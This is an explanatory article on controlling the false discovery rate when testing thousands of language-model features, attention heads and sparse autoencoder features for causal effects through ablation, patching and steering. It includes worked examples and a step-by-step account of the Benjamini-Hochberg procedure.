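# Controlling the false discovery rate when screening model features for causal relevance

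## Why testing thousands of features produces false discoveries

The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the findings from many statistical tests run together. Two statisticians defined it in 1995, and it spread early in genetics, where one experiment can test thousands of genes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, now also run thousands of tests. They test parts of a language model for a causal role in some behaviour, and some parts pass by chance.

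### The parts and the interventions

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations. A stack of layers transforms these step by step, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next word. A neuron is one unit inside a layer, and its activation is one number. An attention head is a larger unit that moves information from one word position to another. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, called SAE features, with only a few active at once. A circuit is a set of parts, linked by connections called edges, that together carry out one behaviour. A candidate is any neuron, head, feature or edge under test.

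Researchers intervene on a candidate to learn whether it causes anything. Ablation sets the candidate's activation to zero or to a reference average. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. After the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. When Guo and colleagues zeroed one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, the probability rose to 0.403. Activation patching replaces the candidate's activation with its activation on another prompt, such as a sentence about Brazil. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.

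Researchers usually want to know a feature's intervention effect, which is the average change in a chosen output score over a whole population of prompts, but they can measure it only on a sample. The same ablation on the same prompt gives the same change every time, so chance enters through which prompts are sampled. A feature that raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others may have an average effect of exactly zero and still show a clear effect on a sample of two hundred prompts. Such a feature is a null candidate, meaning that the hypothesis of no effect (or of none above a stated size) is true for it.

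### The arithmetic of 32,768 tests

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if the candidate were null. A common rule is to report every candidate with a p-value below 0.05. A null candidate that passes is a false positive. The power of the rule is the expected share of causal candidates that pass.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated 100,000 comparisons between two groups with no true difference. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fell below 0.05. Screening features at this threshold will likewise pass about 5% of those with no true effect, however many there are.

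Interpretability methods can produce many features to test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. If none of these features affected the behaviour under study, a researcher who tested them all at the 0.05 significance level would still report about 32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,638 of them as relevant.

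Now suppose that 1% of the features (328) are causal and that power is 80%. The table gives the expected counts, with the letters statisticians use for them.

| | Not reported | Reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null candidates | U = 30,818 | V = 1,622 | m₀ = 32,440 |
| Causal candidates | T = 66 | S = 262 | m − m₀ = 328 |
| Total | 30,884 | R = 1,884 | m = 32,768 |

Of the 1,884 reported features, 1,622 (86%) are false discoveries. The researcher sees only the bottom row and cannot tell from the data which of the reported features belong to V and which to S.

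The number of tests drops out of this percentage. If c is the share of candidates that are causal, α the threshold and P the power, the false share is roughly

(1 − c)α / [(1 − c)α + cP].

With α = 0.05 and P = 0.8, the expected share of discoveries that are false is 86% when 1% of the candidates are causal, 36% when 10% are, and 6% when half are. Colquhoun obtained the same 86% for a dementia test applied to a population in which 1% of people have the condition. A large dictionary of features therefore raises the number of false positives and usually lowers c, because a researcher who tests everything has not first set aside the unlikely candidates. Ioannidis (2005) argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that the same holds across science, with findings less likely to be true where researchers test more relationships with less preselection.

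Colquhoun called such percentages "false discovery rates", although the 2014 paper dealt with interpreting single tests. In a 2015 reply to critics, *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun conceded that "false-positive rate" might have caused less confusion, since work on multiple comparisons uses "false discovery rate" in a different context.

### Limiting any error, or the share of errors

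The older remedy limits the family-wise error rate (FWER), which is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests, P(V ≥ 1). The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 32,768 features, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0000015.

Assume that all 328 causal features have the same effect, just large enough to give a two-sided z-test, a standard test for a mean, 80% power at a threshold of 0.05. At the Bonferroni threshold, power falls to about 2%, and the researcher finds about 7 of them. A threshold of 0.001 would yield about 102 true finds and 32 false ones, so 24% of the list would be false. That may be tolerable, but nobody could have known the 24% in advance, because it depends on how many features are causal and how strong their effects are, which the study is meant to find out.

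Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed to fix the share of errors in advance and let the threshold follow. Two quantities need to be kept apart:

- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of null candidates among those reported in one particular study. It counts as 0 when the study reports nothing.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the study.

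Screening was one of the intended uses of false discovery rate control. A chemist screening compounds for drug candidates can tolerate some false leads, but too many would burden the confirmatory phase that follows. An interpretability researcher is in much the same position if the screen produces a list of features for closer study.

When every candidate is null, any reported feature is a false discovery, so the FDP is either 0 or 1 and the FDR equals the FWER. When some candidates are causal, the FDR is no larger than the FWER and can be much smaller, so a procedure that controls only the FDR can have more power. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets the p-value threshold from the data and keeps the FDR at or below a chosen level when the tests are independent.

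### What an FDR of 10% means

Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to cap the false discovery proportion (FDP) in every study. They explained that this is impossible because, if all the candidates are null, one reported discovery makes the FDP 1. They capped the average FDP instead, so the FDP in any one study can still be well above the cap.

Basu, Saretto and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance*, describe an extreme case in which a method finds nothing in half of all studies and produces lists that are 20% false in the other half. Its FDR is exactly 10% because the FDR averages over all studies, including those with no discoveries. They also simulated a more ordinary case, repeating a study of 5,000 tests 5,000 times, with a fifth of the tests on real effects. When a method aimed for an FDR of 10%, the share of false discoveries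 exceeded 10% in roughly half of the repetitions.

An FDR target of 10% means that, if the method's assumptions hold, the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions of the whole study is at most 10%. The share in any one list can be higher. Enkhbayar selected 129 features at a target of 10% and suggested that researchers could then report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The method doesn't guarantee this, because five of those 129 features might be false, or thirty might be.

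Dependence between tests makes the results of a single study even less predictable. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*, cite a result that even weak dependence can change the variance of the FDP while leaving the FDR unaffected in large problems. *FDR control with adaptive procedures and FDR monotonicity* (2009) reports simulations in which dependence skewed the distribution of the FDP so much that control of the mean was "almost irrelevant". Tests of model features can be dependent because researchers normally measure every feature on the same prompts, so an unusual batch can distort many estimates together.

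A researcher who needs to limit false discoveries in individual studies, not just on average, can control the false discovery exceedance, which is the probability that the false discovery proportion (FDP) goes above a set limit. With a limit of 10% and an exceedance of 5%, at least 95% of studies produce a list that is no more than 10% false. The cutoff is usually stricter than under FDR control, so the list is shorter.

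### Dead salmon, in a scanner and in BERT

A well-known warning about uncorrected tests comes from brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and tested each voxel (a small block of the image) for a response. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, they found a cluster of active voxels in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. When they controlled either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no active voxels remained, even at a relaxed level of 0.25.

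*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on the language model BERT, with random weights in place of trained ones. The paper runs this untrained model on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averages the activations over each sentence. It then breaks each layer's averages into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Some components correlated with the sentiment of the review at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict sentiment from the activations, was also more accurate than one would expect with an untrained network.

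The correlations are individually weak and, according to the paper, unlikely to survive a multiple-testing correction, whether Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. The probe's result is harder to rule out this way because it reflects a real association, which more data would only make more significant. A random network still gives different words different activations, so averaging over a sentence preserves some information about its words, and words like "awful" carry sentiment.

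A larger experiment in the same paper used 1,000 sentences to compare sentiment probes trained on BERT with probes trained on 100 copies of the model with fresh random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the task was labelling parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

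The paper sorts such failures into four modes:

- Estimation error is variation across datasets, random seeds and settings, and includes the failure to correct for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. If two units both copy the input and either one suffices for the output, a circuit containing only the first reproduces the behaviour, and so does a circuit containing only the second.
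- A mismatch between estimand and claim arises when researchers measure one quantity and draw a conclusion about another, for instance when they take a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes sentiment.

The BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch. Correcting for multiple tests removes chance false positives, which are one part of estimation error, but does not affect the other three modes.

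The mismatch between association and causal effect also appears in trained models. In the Turkey example, Guo and colleagues had used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select 39 features whose activations vary with the model's output. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while the feature that raised it to 0.403 ranked 23rd. They chose this example after the fact, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen. But they also proved that activations alone do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. A list with a well-controlled FDR for association can therefore still include many features with little or no causal effect.

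Testing the interventions themselves removes that mismatch but brings back the problem of running thousands of tests. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a survey of their field, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) observe that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement. They write that researchers still need multiple-testing frameworks for validating circuits when they screen thousands of neurons. They also report that SAEs already yield tens of millions of candidate features. At a threshold of 0.05, about half a million of every ten million null features would pass as discoveries.

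## What it means for a feature to have no causal effect

Procedures that limit false discoveries assume that every candidate is either null or not. For a part of a language model, "no effect" is too vague to test until the researcher specifies the output score, the prompts, the intervention, and how small an effect counts as none.

### The quantity under test

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the quantity behind such claims as an average over prompts and interventions:

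θ = E[Y(X, I)], where X follows D and I follows Π.

X is a prompt, and D is the population of prompts that the claim is about. I is an intervention, and Π is the rule for picking interventions. Y is the measured score. If Y is the change in output that an ablation produces, θ is the intervention effect. If the researcher always sets the feature to zero, Π allows only one intervention, so only the prompt varies. In resample ablation, the researcher replaces the feature's activation with its value on another, randomly drawn prompt, so the intervention varies too.

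Because the network is deterministic, a claim about only the prompts tested needs no significance test, because θ is then the average change measured on those prompts. One of the tasks Guo and colleagues used consists of subtraction problems such as "74 - 31 =", in which both numbers have two digits and the answer is not negative. They drew 600 of the 4,095 such problems that exist. A researcher could ablate a feature on all 4,095 and know its average effect on the task exactly, so no feature could pass the screen by chance.

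Most claims cover more than the prompts tested, so the standard error depends on the number of independent draws in the sample. Guo and colleagues built 1,020 prompts by combining 51 countries with 20 sentence templates. These prompts are the whole population if the claim is only about those countries and templates, but for a claim about countries in general, the number of independent draws is closer to 51.

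Whether a feature's average effect is zero also depends on how the effect is scored. Asiaee's guarantees require scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a behaviour that a patch restores, with negative values clipped to 0. If a patch helps on some prompts and hurts equally on others, its average raw effect is zero, but its average clipped score is positive because the harm counts as 0. A test of whether the average clipped score is exactly zero would reject the null hypothesis for many candidates whose average raw effect is zero.

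### One candidate under several interventions

The choice of Π can change the answer as much as the choice of prompts can. Asiaee compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, by swapping some of these units' activations between two images in both networks and checking whether the predictions still matched. The predictions agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

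In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put the usual ablations on one scale. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. For a neuron that carries the model's true-or-false verdict, a dose of +1 is its normal activation, −1 is its activation on the other statement in the pair, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron no longer separates true from false.

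Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to its average of 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is further from normal than a full swap (a dose of −1). If the activations were 1 and −1 instead, setting the neuron to zero would give a dose of 0. So zero ablation and mean ablation can remove different amounts of signal, and the difference varies from prompt to prompt. Two researchers can therefore ablate the same neuron correctly and reach different conclusions about its causal effect.

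The hypothesis that a feature has no causal effect can be true for ablation and false for steering. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small artificial network whose true features were known. Some pairs of true features pointed in opposite directions along the same line in activation space. An SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, so a feature that fires for the first member of a pair has zero activation when the second is present. Ablating it on those inputs changes nothing, but steering backwards along its direction brings out the second feature. In five such pairs, Bal found ablation effects of exactly zero and strong, specific steering effects.

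### Three null hypotheses

Once θ is fixed, the researcher must choose what to test it against. Three kinds of null hypothesis are in use:

- The point null states that the effect is exactly zero, θ = 0.
- The minimum-effect null states that the effect is no larger than a chosen size, |θ| ≤ δ.
- The matched-control null states that the effect is no larger than that of randomly chosen candidates with similar properties, such as the same layer and a similar level of activity.

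The point null is the usual default, and whether a study rejects it depends heavily on the number of prompts. Suppose that ablating a feature raises the logit of the correct answer by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. (A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.) This increase would move a probability of 35.0% to about 35.2%. The z-score is the average divided by its standard error, which is 0.5/√n for n prompts. With 400 prompts, the z-score is 0.01/0.025 = 0.4, which is no evidence of an effect. With 100,000 prompts, it is 6.3, well above the threshold of about 4.8 for a Bonferroni correction across 32,768 tests.

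A test of the minimum-effect null subtracts δ from the size of the estimate before dividing by the standard error. The table compares this feature with one whose effect is 0.08 logits, using the same standard deviation and δ = 0.05. It assumes that each estimate equals the true effect.

| True effect | Prompts | z against the point null | z against the minimum-effect null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
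| 0.01 | 100,000 | 6.3 | −25.3 |
| 0.08 | 400 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.08 | 100,000 | 50.6 | 19.0 |

More prompts push both features over the line for the point null. For the minimum-effect null, they separate the features.

Among features that fire, probably few have an average effect of exactly zero. Most active parts of a network add something to the activations that later layers use, and there is little reason for the effects to cancel exactly on average. If almost no candidate is null, almost no discovery is false, so a researcher with enough prompts can report nearly every active feature at a very low false discovery rate (FDR), producing a list that is correct but of little use.

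The weakness of the minimum-effect null is that someone has to choose δ, preferably before seeing the results. Guo and colleagues used 0.001 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability as a cutoff for negligible effects. They applied it to 756 feature-task pairs that had all passed a Benjamini-Hochberg test for association with the output. In 208 of them (28%), the estimated first-order effect of ablation was at or below this very low cutoff.

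### Comparing features with matched controls

Matched controls avoid an arbitrary δ by comparing a feature's effect with the effects of other features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses them to test features that respond to one particular token (a word or a piece of a word). The paper pairs each such feature in the model Gemma-2-2B with five random features of similar activation strength, ablated at the same positions. Ablating the single-token features did more damage, with a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁴, which is so small in large part because there were thousands of pairs. The effect size is more informative. It was between 0.56 and 0.70 on a scale where 0 means no tendency and 1 means that the single-token feature always does more damage. Among the features with the weakest activations it was still 0.27 to 0.43, so activation strength alone does not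 explain the difference.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a larger contrast between selected features and controls. The experiment labelled SAE features in two small Pythia models with the next token that their activations best indicated. It then removed each feature's contribution on fresh text and checked whether the model became worse at predicting that token in particular. Of 405 strongly associated features, 45% (about 182) passed, compared with 0.5% of controls from the same layer with similar firing rates and strengths. At the controls' rate, about 2 of the 405 would have passed.

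Failing the test does not show that the remaining 55% of features have no causal effect. To check whether the test could detect effects, the experiment included directions that should affect the token. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller model. In the larger model, these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so a failed test there is weak evidence about the feature. A second test activated features where they are normally inactive. It supported 65% of the features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

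Failing to reject the null hypothesis is also weak evidence that an intervention has no side effects. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares ablating a chosen set of features with ablating an equally large random set. One of its criteria, fixed in advance, is that ablating the chosen set should barely affect well-formed sentences. The effect must stay within a small threshold and must not differ significantly from the random set's effect. Lowering the significance level to correct for many tests, or using fewer sentences, makes the second condition easier to meet, so the evidence that side effects are small comes mostly from the threshold.

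Matched controls show only how a feature's effect compares with theirs. If ablating any feature in a layer disrupts the model, a feature can have a large effect that still does not exceed those of its controls. That result is useful to someone looking for a specialised feature, but it does not mean that the feature has no effect. If the controls have almost no effect, even a tiny effect can exceed all of theirs. A researcher can report only features whose effects exceed both those of their controls and a minimum size.

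### Why activations alone do not settle the question

Many studies choose features by how their activations vary with the output and only then intervene on a few. Guo and colleagues proved that activations alone cannot determine what an intervention will do, and a small example shows why. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ equals 3 on every prompt in the sample, and the model's output is F = x₁. The function G = x₁ + 5(x₂ − 3) gives the same output on all those prompts, so every correlation, probe or rank test gives the same result for F and G. Steering by adding 1 to x₂ leaves the output of F unchanged but raises the output of G by 5. With another number in place of 5, the steering effect could have any size and either sign.

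The general proof works the same way. Unless other assumptions rule out functions like G, it applies whenever the average edit moves activations in a direction along which the observed prompts do not differ. This was nearly always true in the evaluation data. Prompts were compared within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. Differences among eleven prompts cover at most ten independent directions, while the models' activations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at each position. Typically, over 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside the directions covered by the group. That percentage partly reflects the size of the groups, since larger groups would cover more of the space.

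A researcher with access to the model's weights can tell F and G apart by running the intervention. Estimating the effect from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes, takes less compute because it needs only one backward pass per prompt. Multiplying the edit by the gradient and averaging over prompts gives a first-order estimate of the effect. Guo and colleagues call this estimate the intervention attribution, α.

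They compared α with ρ, the change that a linear probe predicts. Their probe regresses the output on the feature's score at the last position of the prompt, and ρ is the slope multiplied by the average edit. The gap splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

The Stein residual arises when the slope across prompts differs from the average local slope. For example, an output might be flat at 0 for activations near 0, flat at 1 for activations near 1, and rise in between. If every prompt has an activation of either 0 or 1, the regression slope is 1 but the gradient on every prompt is 0.

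The omitted-variable term arises when other activations correlate with the probed one. If two coordinates are always equal and the model uses only the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but steering the first doesn't change the model's output.

The edit-gradient covariance is nonzero when the model's responsiveness tends to rise or fall with the size of the edit. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on half of the prompts, and the gradient along its direction is 1 on the other half and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives an estimated effect of −0.25, but the true first-order effect of ablation is 0 because the feature is inactive on every prompt where the model would respond. Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, so its covariance term is zero.

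Across four models and eleven tasks, the first-order effect of steering the selected features was typically 3 to 5% of what the probe implied. Guo and colleagues also ablated single features. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the resulting change in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17 to 35%.

The probe's score looks worse than chance partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong, and the probe predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the last position. Probes that averaged over all positions rarely had this problem, but their sign still differed from that of the attribution in 16 to 54% of cases. Noise explains some of those disagreements. Among the 141 pairs where both the probe's slope and the steering attribution differed clearly from zero, 27, or about a fifth, had opposite signs. This is probably the fairest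 single figure for how often association gives the wrong direction for a feature's effect.

Gradients sometimes predict the effect of an intervention less well than a probe does. In the example where the output is flat at both ends, ablating a feature from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, which the probe predicts correctly and the gradient misses. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their maximum activation, the first-order estimate was also off, by more than half its own size for most of the features they had selected by association. Gradients can therefore narrow down a large set of candidates with little compute, but the claim to test is about the intervention itself.

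### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

Running an intervention helps only if the code performs it correctly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was supposed to ablate single attention heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 heads. In each layer, a matrix mixes the heads' outputs together. The program set a slice of numbers to zero after this step, when each number could already contain contributions from every head in the layer. It should have set one head's numbers to zero before the mixing.

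Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which the model sees four random words followed by the first three again and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. A multiple-testing correction does not protect against such an error, because the faulty ablation also changes the output, and does so in the same way every time.

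The choice of score can also hide effects. In a second task, GPT-2 small answered no addition problems correctly, so no ablation could reduce its accuracy. A study that used accuracy there would have found that removing heads does no harm. On the copying task, the model was right 99.5% of the time, and removing a head could lower its confidence considerably without changing any answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

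With the corrected method, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and measured their effects on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. The average effect was 0.029 for the first group and 0.051 for the second. No set had as large an effect as the chosen five, so the p-value was 0.001 in both comparisons, the lowest that 1,000 draws allow.

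That floor becomes a problem in large screens, because reaching a Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features would take about 655,000 control draws per test. Huang's test uses the average of five heads, so it does not show that each head beats its controls.

The evidence that the five heads matter specifically for copying was weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying and compared the difference with that for random heads. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger run planned in advance. The same comparison in DistilGPT2 gave a p-value of 0.001. So the heads chosen in GPT-2 small clearly affect copying, but they may do so by disrupting the model more generally. Setting a head to zero also creates activations that never occurred in training, and Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean or resample ablation to measure how much this contributed.

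### When removing either of two heads changes nothing

A correct ablation with a sensitive score can still mislead readers about how a network works. For example, heads A and B may both pass on the information needed for an answer when a later layer needs only one copy.

| Heads left in place | Logit advantage of the right answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 |
| B only | 4 |
| A only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

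Suppose ablating feature A alone has no effect on a behaviour, and neither does ablating feature B alone, but ablating both destroys it. Both features are null candidates. Testing more prompts would not reveal their role, because the effect of each single ablation is exactly zero. The null hypothesis that ablating A alone changes nothing is true, so the test is correct not to reject it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that A plays no part in the behaviour.

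*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that methods based on single ablations will systematically miss redundant components, and traces this problem to a standard puzzle in philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one throw at a time identifies neither as a cause. Mueller noted that, as of 2024, nobody had shown full redundancy of this kind in a large language model. More often, each component adds a little, and a continuous score can detect its share.

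*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) provides a later example from models that process both images and text, using pictures that conflict with what the model has learned. In one model, Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads promote the learned answer, and ablating them together often changes the prediction. In 85.5% of the examples where the joint ablation changed the prediction, ablating any single head did not. Individual ablations still lowered the learned answer's advantage by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so a researcher who counted only changed answers would have missed most of these contributions. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect, so redundancy differs between models.

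Later parts of the network can also shrink an effect by compensating for the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to measure this compensation. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 logits to the right answer but ablating it lowers that answer's logit by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3. If they made up nearly all of it, the head would look null even though its direct contribution is large.

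Ahmad and colleagues argue that little of this is a reaction to damage. In their four models, they tested 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the neurons that carry the true-or-false verdict. With the FDR controlled at 5%, 68 of them responded in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those pushed against the verdict. They also do this in the intact model, and weakening the verdict signal weakens the push. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from a contribution of −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers reduced the signal and then reversed it. Its contribution passed through zero in between, and a test at that dose would have classified the neuron as null.

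Testing combinations would address this, but it takes a lot of computation. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and 32,768 features form about 537 million. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the set, and testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and activating it where it is not. In the two-head example, a researcher could start with both heads removed and restore only A. The advantage would go from 0 back to 4, which reveals A's role. Restoring A when B is missing is a different intervention from removing A when B is present, so it has its own θ and null hypothesis.

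### Should papers state their identification assumptions?

Finding that ablating a head changes nothing does not establish that the head plays no part. This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether θ would answer the causal question even if it were known exactly. Asiaee states that statistical guarantees cover only estimation, which concerns how accurately a sample reveals θ.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should have to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Each paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate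 a normally inactive parallel pathway. One assumption of ablation is that the representation is located in the ablated component rather than spread across many.

Lin and Liu argue mainly that unstated assumptions have already failed. They point to work showing that patching a direction can change behaviour in the expected way even though the model does not normally rely on that direction. Other researchers compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same data and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one, which is a problem for papers that treat SAE features as the model's own units. Lin and Liu note that economists still argue about causal claims but expect authors to state their assumptions first.

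An audit of ten well-known interpretability papers checked whether they stated their identification assumptions. None had a section on them, and four did not state any. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more did so in part. The ten papers were chosen by hand and are not presented as an estimate for the whole field. A second audit found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, where such a section would not appear. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had disclosed assumptions at all.

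Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first, from researchers who see interpretability as engineering, is that it does not need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that such papers can avoid the requirement by not using causal language. The second is that it is too early for formal rules. They reply that the proposal imposes no particular theory and requires only assumptions that the methods already need. The third is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu accept that risk and want reviewers to look for assumptions that evidence could contradict, but they have no data on whether reviewers would.

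Another argument against a uniform rule is that what researchers must show should depend on what they claim. To claim only that ablating a feature lowers a stated score on a stated population of prompts, they need correct code and a fair sample but almost no theory about the network, because they can carry out that exact intervention. To call the same feature "the" mechanism for a behaviour, they also need to rule out parallel routes and backup components. For a screen of thousands of features, a reasonable minimum is to state the score, the prompt population, the intervention and the null hypothesis, because readers otherwise cannot tell what a false discovery would be.

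## The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applied to intervention effects

After fixing the score, the prompts, the intervention and the null hypothesis, a researcher computes a p-value for each candidate. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure then determines how small a p-value must be for a candidate to pass the screen. Its results can only be as reliable as the p-values.

### From ablations to p-values

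Suppose a researcher scores a model on n prompts, ablates one candidate feature, and scores the model again on the same prompts. The average of the n per-prompt differences estimates the intervention effect.

The paired t-test divides this average by its standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution. It works well when there are many prompts and no small group of them dominates the average. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses it over 100 examples to compare the damage from ablating a chosen set of neurons with the damage from ablating a matched random set.

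A sign-flip test does not need the normal approximation. If the ablation has no systematic effect, a change of +0.3 on some prompt could just as well have been −0.3. The researcher flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the real one. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), which uses the test to compare the accuracy of models, computes the p-value as

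p = (1 + number of flips at least as extreme) / (1 + number of flips).

The added 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible ones, so the p-value can never be zero. With few prompts, the researcher can try every combination of signs instead. If an ablation lowers the score by similar amounts on all five prompts, only two of the 32 combinations (all minus and all plus) are as extreme, so p = 2/32, or about 0.06.

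Each sign flip should cover one independent draw. To support a claim about countries in general, a researcher using Guo and colleagues' prompts would flip the signs of all 20 differences from one country together.

The sign-flip test assumes that a null candidate's differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, which is a stronger condition than averaging zero. Suppose ablating a feature raises the score by 9 on a tenth of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is zero, but a sample of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of missing all the large increases. Every difference in that sample is −1, and the p-value is about 0.000002. The t-test also fails on such a sample because the differences don't vary. With 200 prompts, the chance of missing every large increase is below one in a billion.

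A researcher can also compare a candidate with random controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) measures the effect of removing a chosen direction from a layer's activations, then the effects of removing 500 random directions from the same layer. The formula is the same as before, with controls in place of flips, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. The paper adjusts its eight main tests with the Holm procedure, a slightly more powerful version of the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest of m p-values with the significance level divided by m, the next with the level divided by m − 1, and so on until one fails. All eight adjusted p-values were at most 0.02, close to 8/501 (about 0.016), the lowest possible with eight tests and 500 controls.

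### The rule and a worked example

BH takes m p-values and a target q for the false discovery rate (FDR):

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p(1) to p(m).
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ qk/m.
3. Report the k candidates with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

The table applies the rule to ten p-values with q = 0.1.

| Rank k | p-value | Threshold qk/m | Estimated false share, 10 × p(k)/k | Reported |
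|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.0% | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 4.0% | yes |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.03 | 10.7% | yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 8.8% | yes |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 9.8% | yes |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 15.0% | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 28.6% | no |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 50.0% | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 66.7% | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 90.0% | no |

The fifth p-value is the last one at or below its threshold, so BH selects the first five candidates. They include the third, even though its p-value of 0.032 is above its threshold of 0.03.

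BH chooses the longest list of candidates whose estimated share of false discoveries is at most q. If all ten candidates were null, a cutoff of t would let through 10t of them on average, so 10t/k estimates the share of false discoveries in a list of k. A list that stops at the third candidate, with a cutoff of 0.032, has an estimated share of 10.7%, which is above q. Raising the cutoff to 0.049 adds two more discoveries and lowers the estimate to 9.8%.

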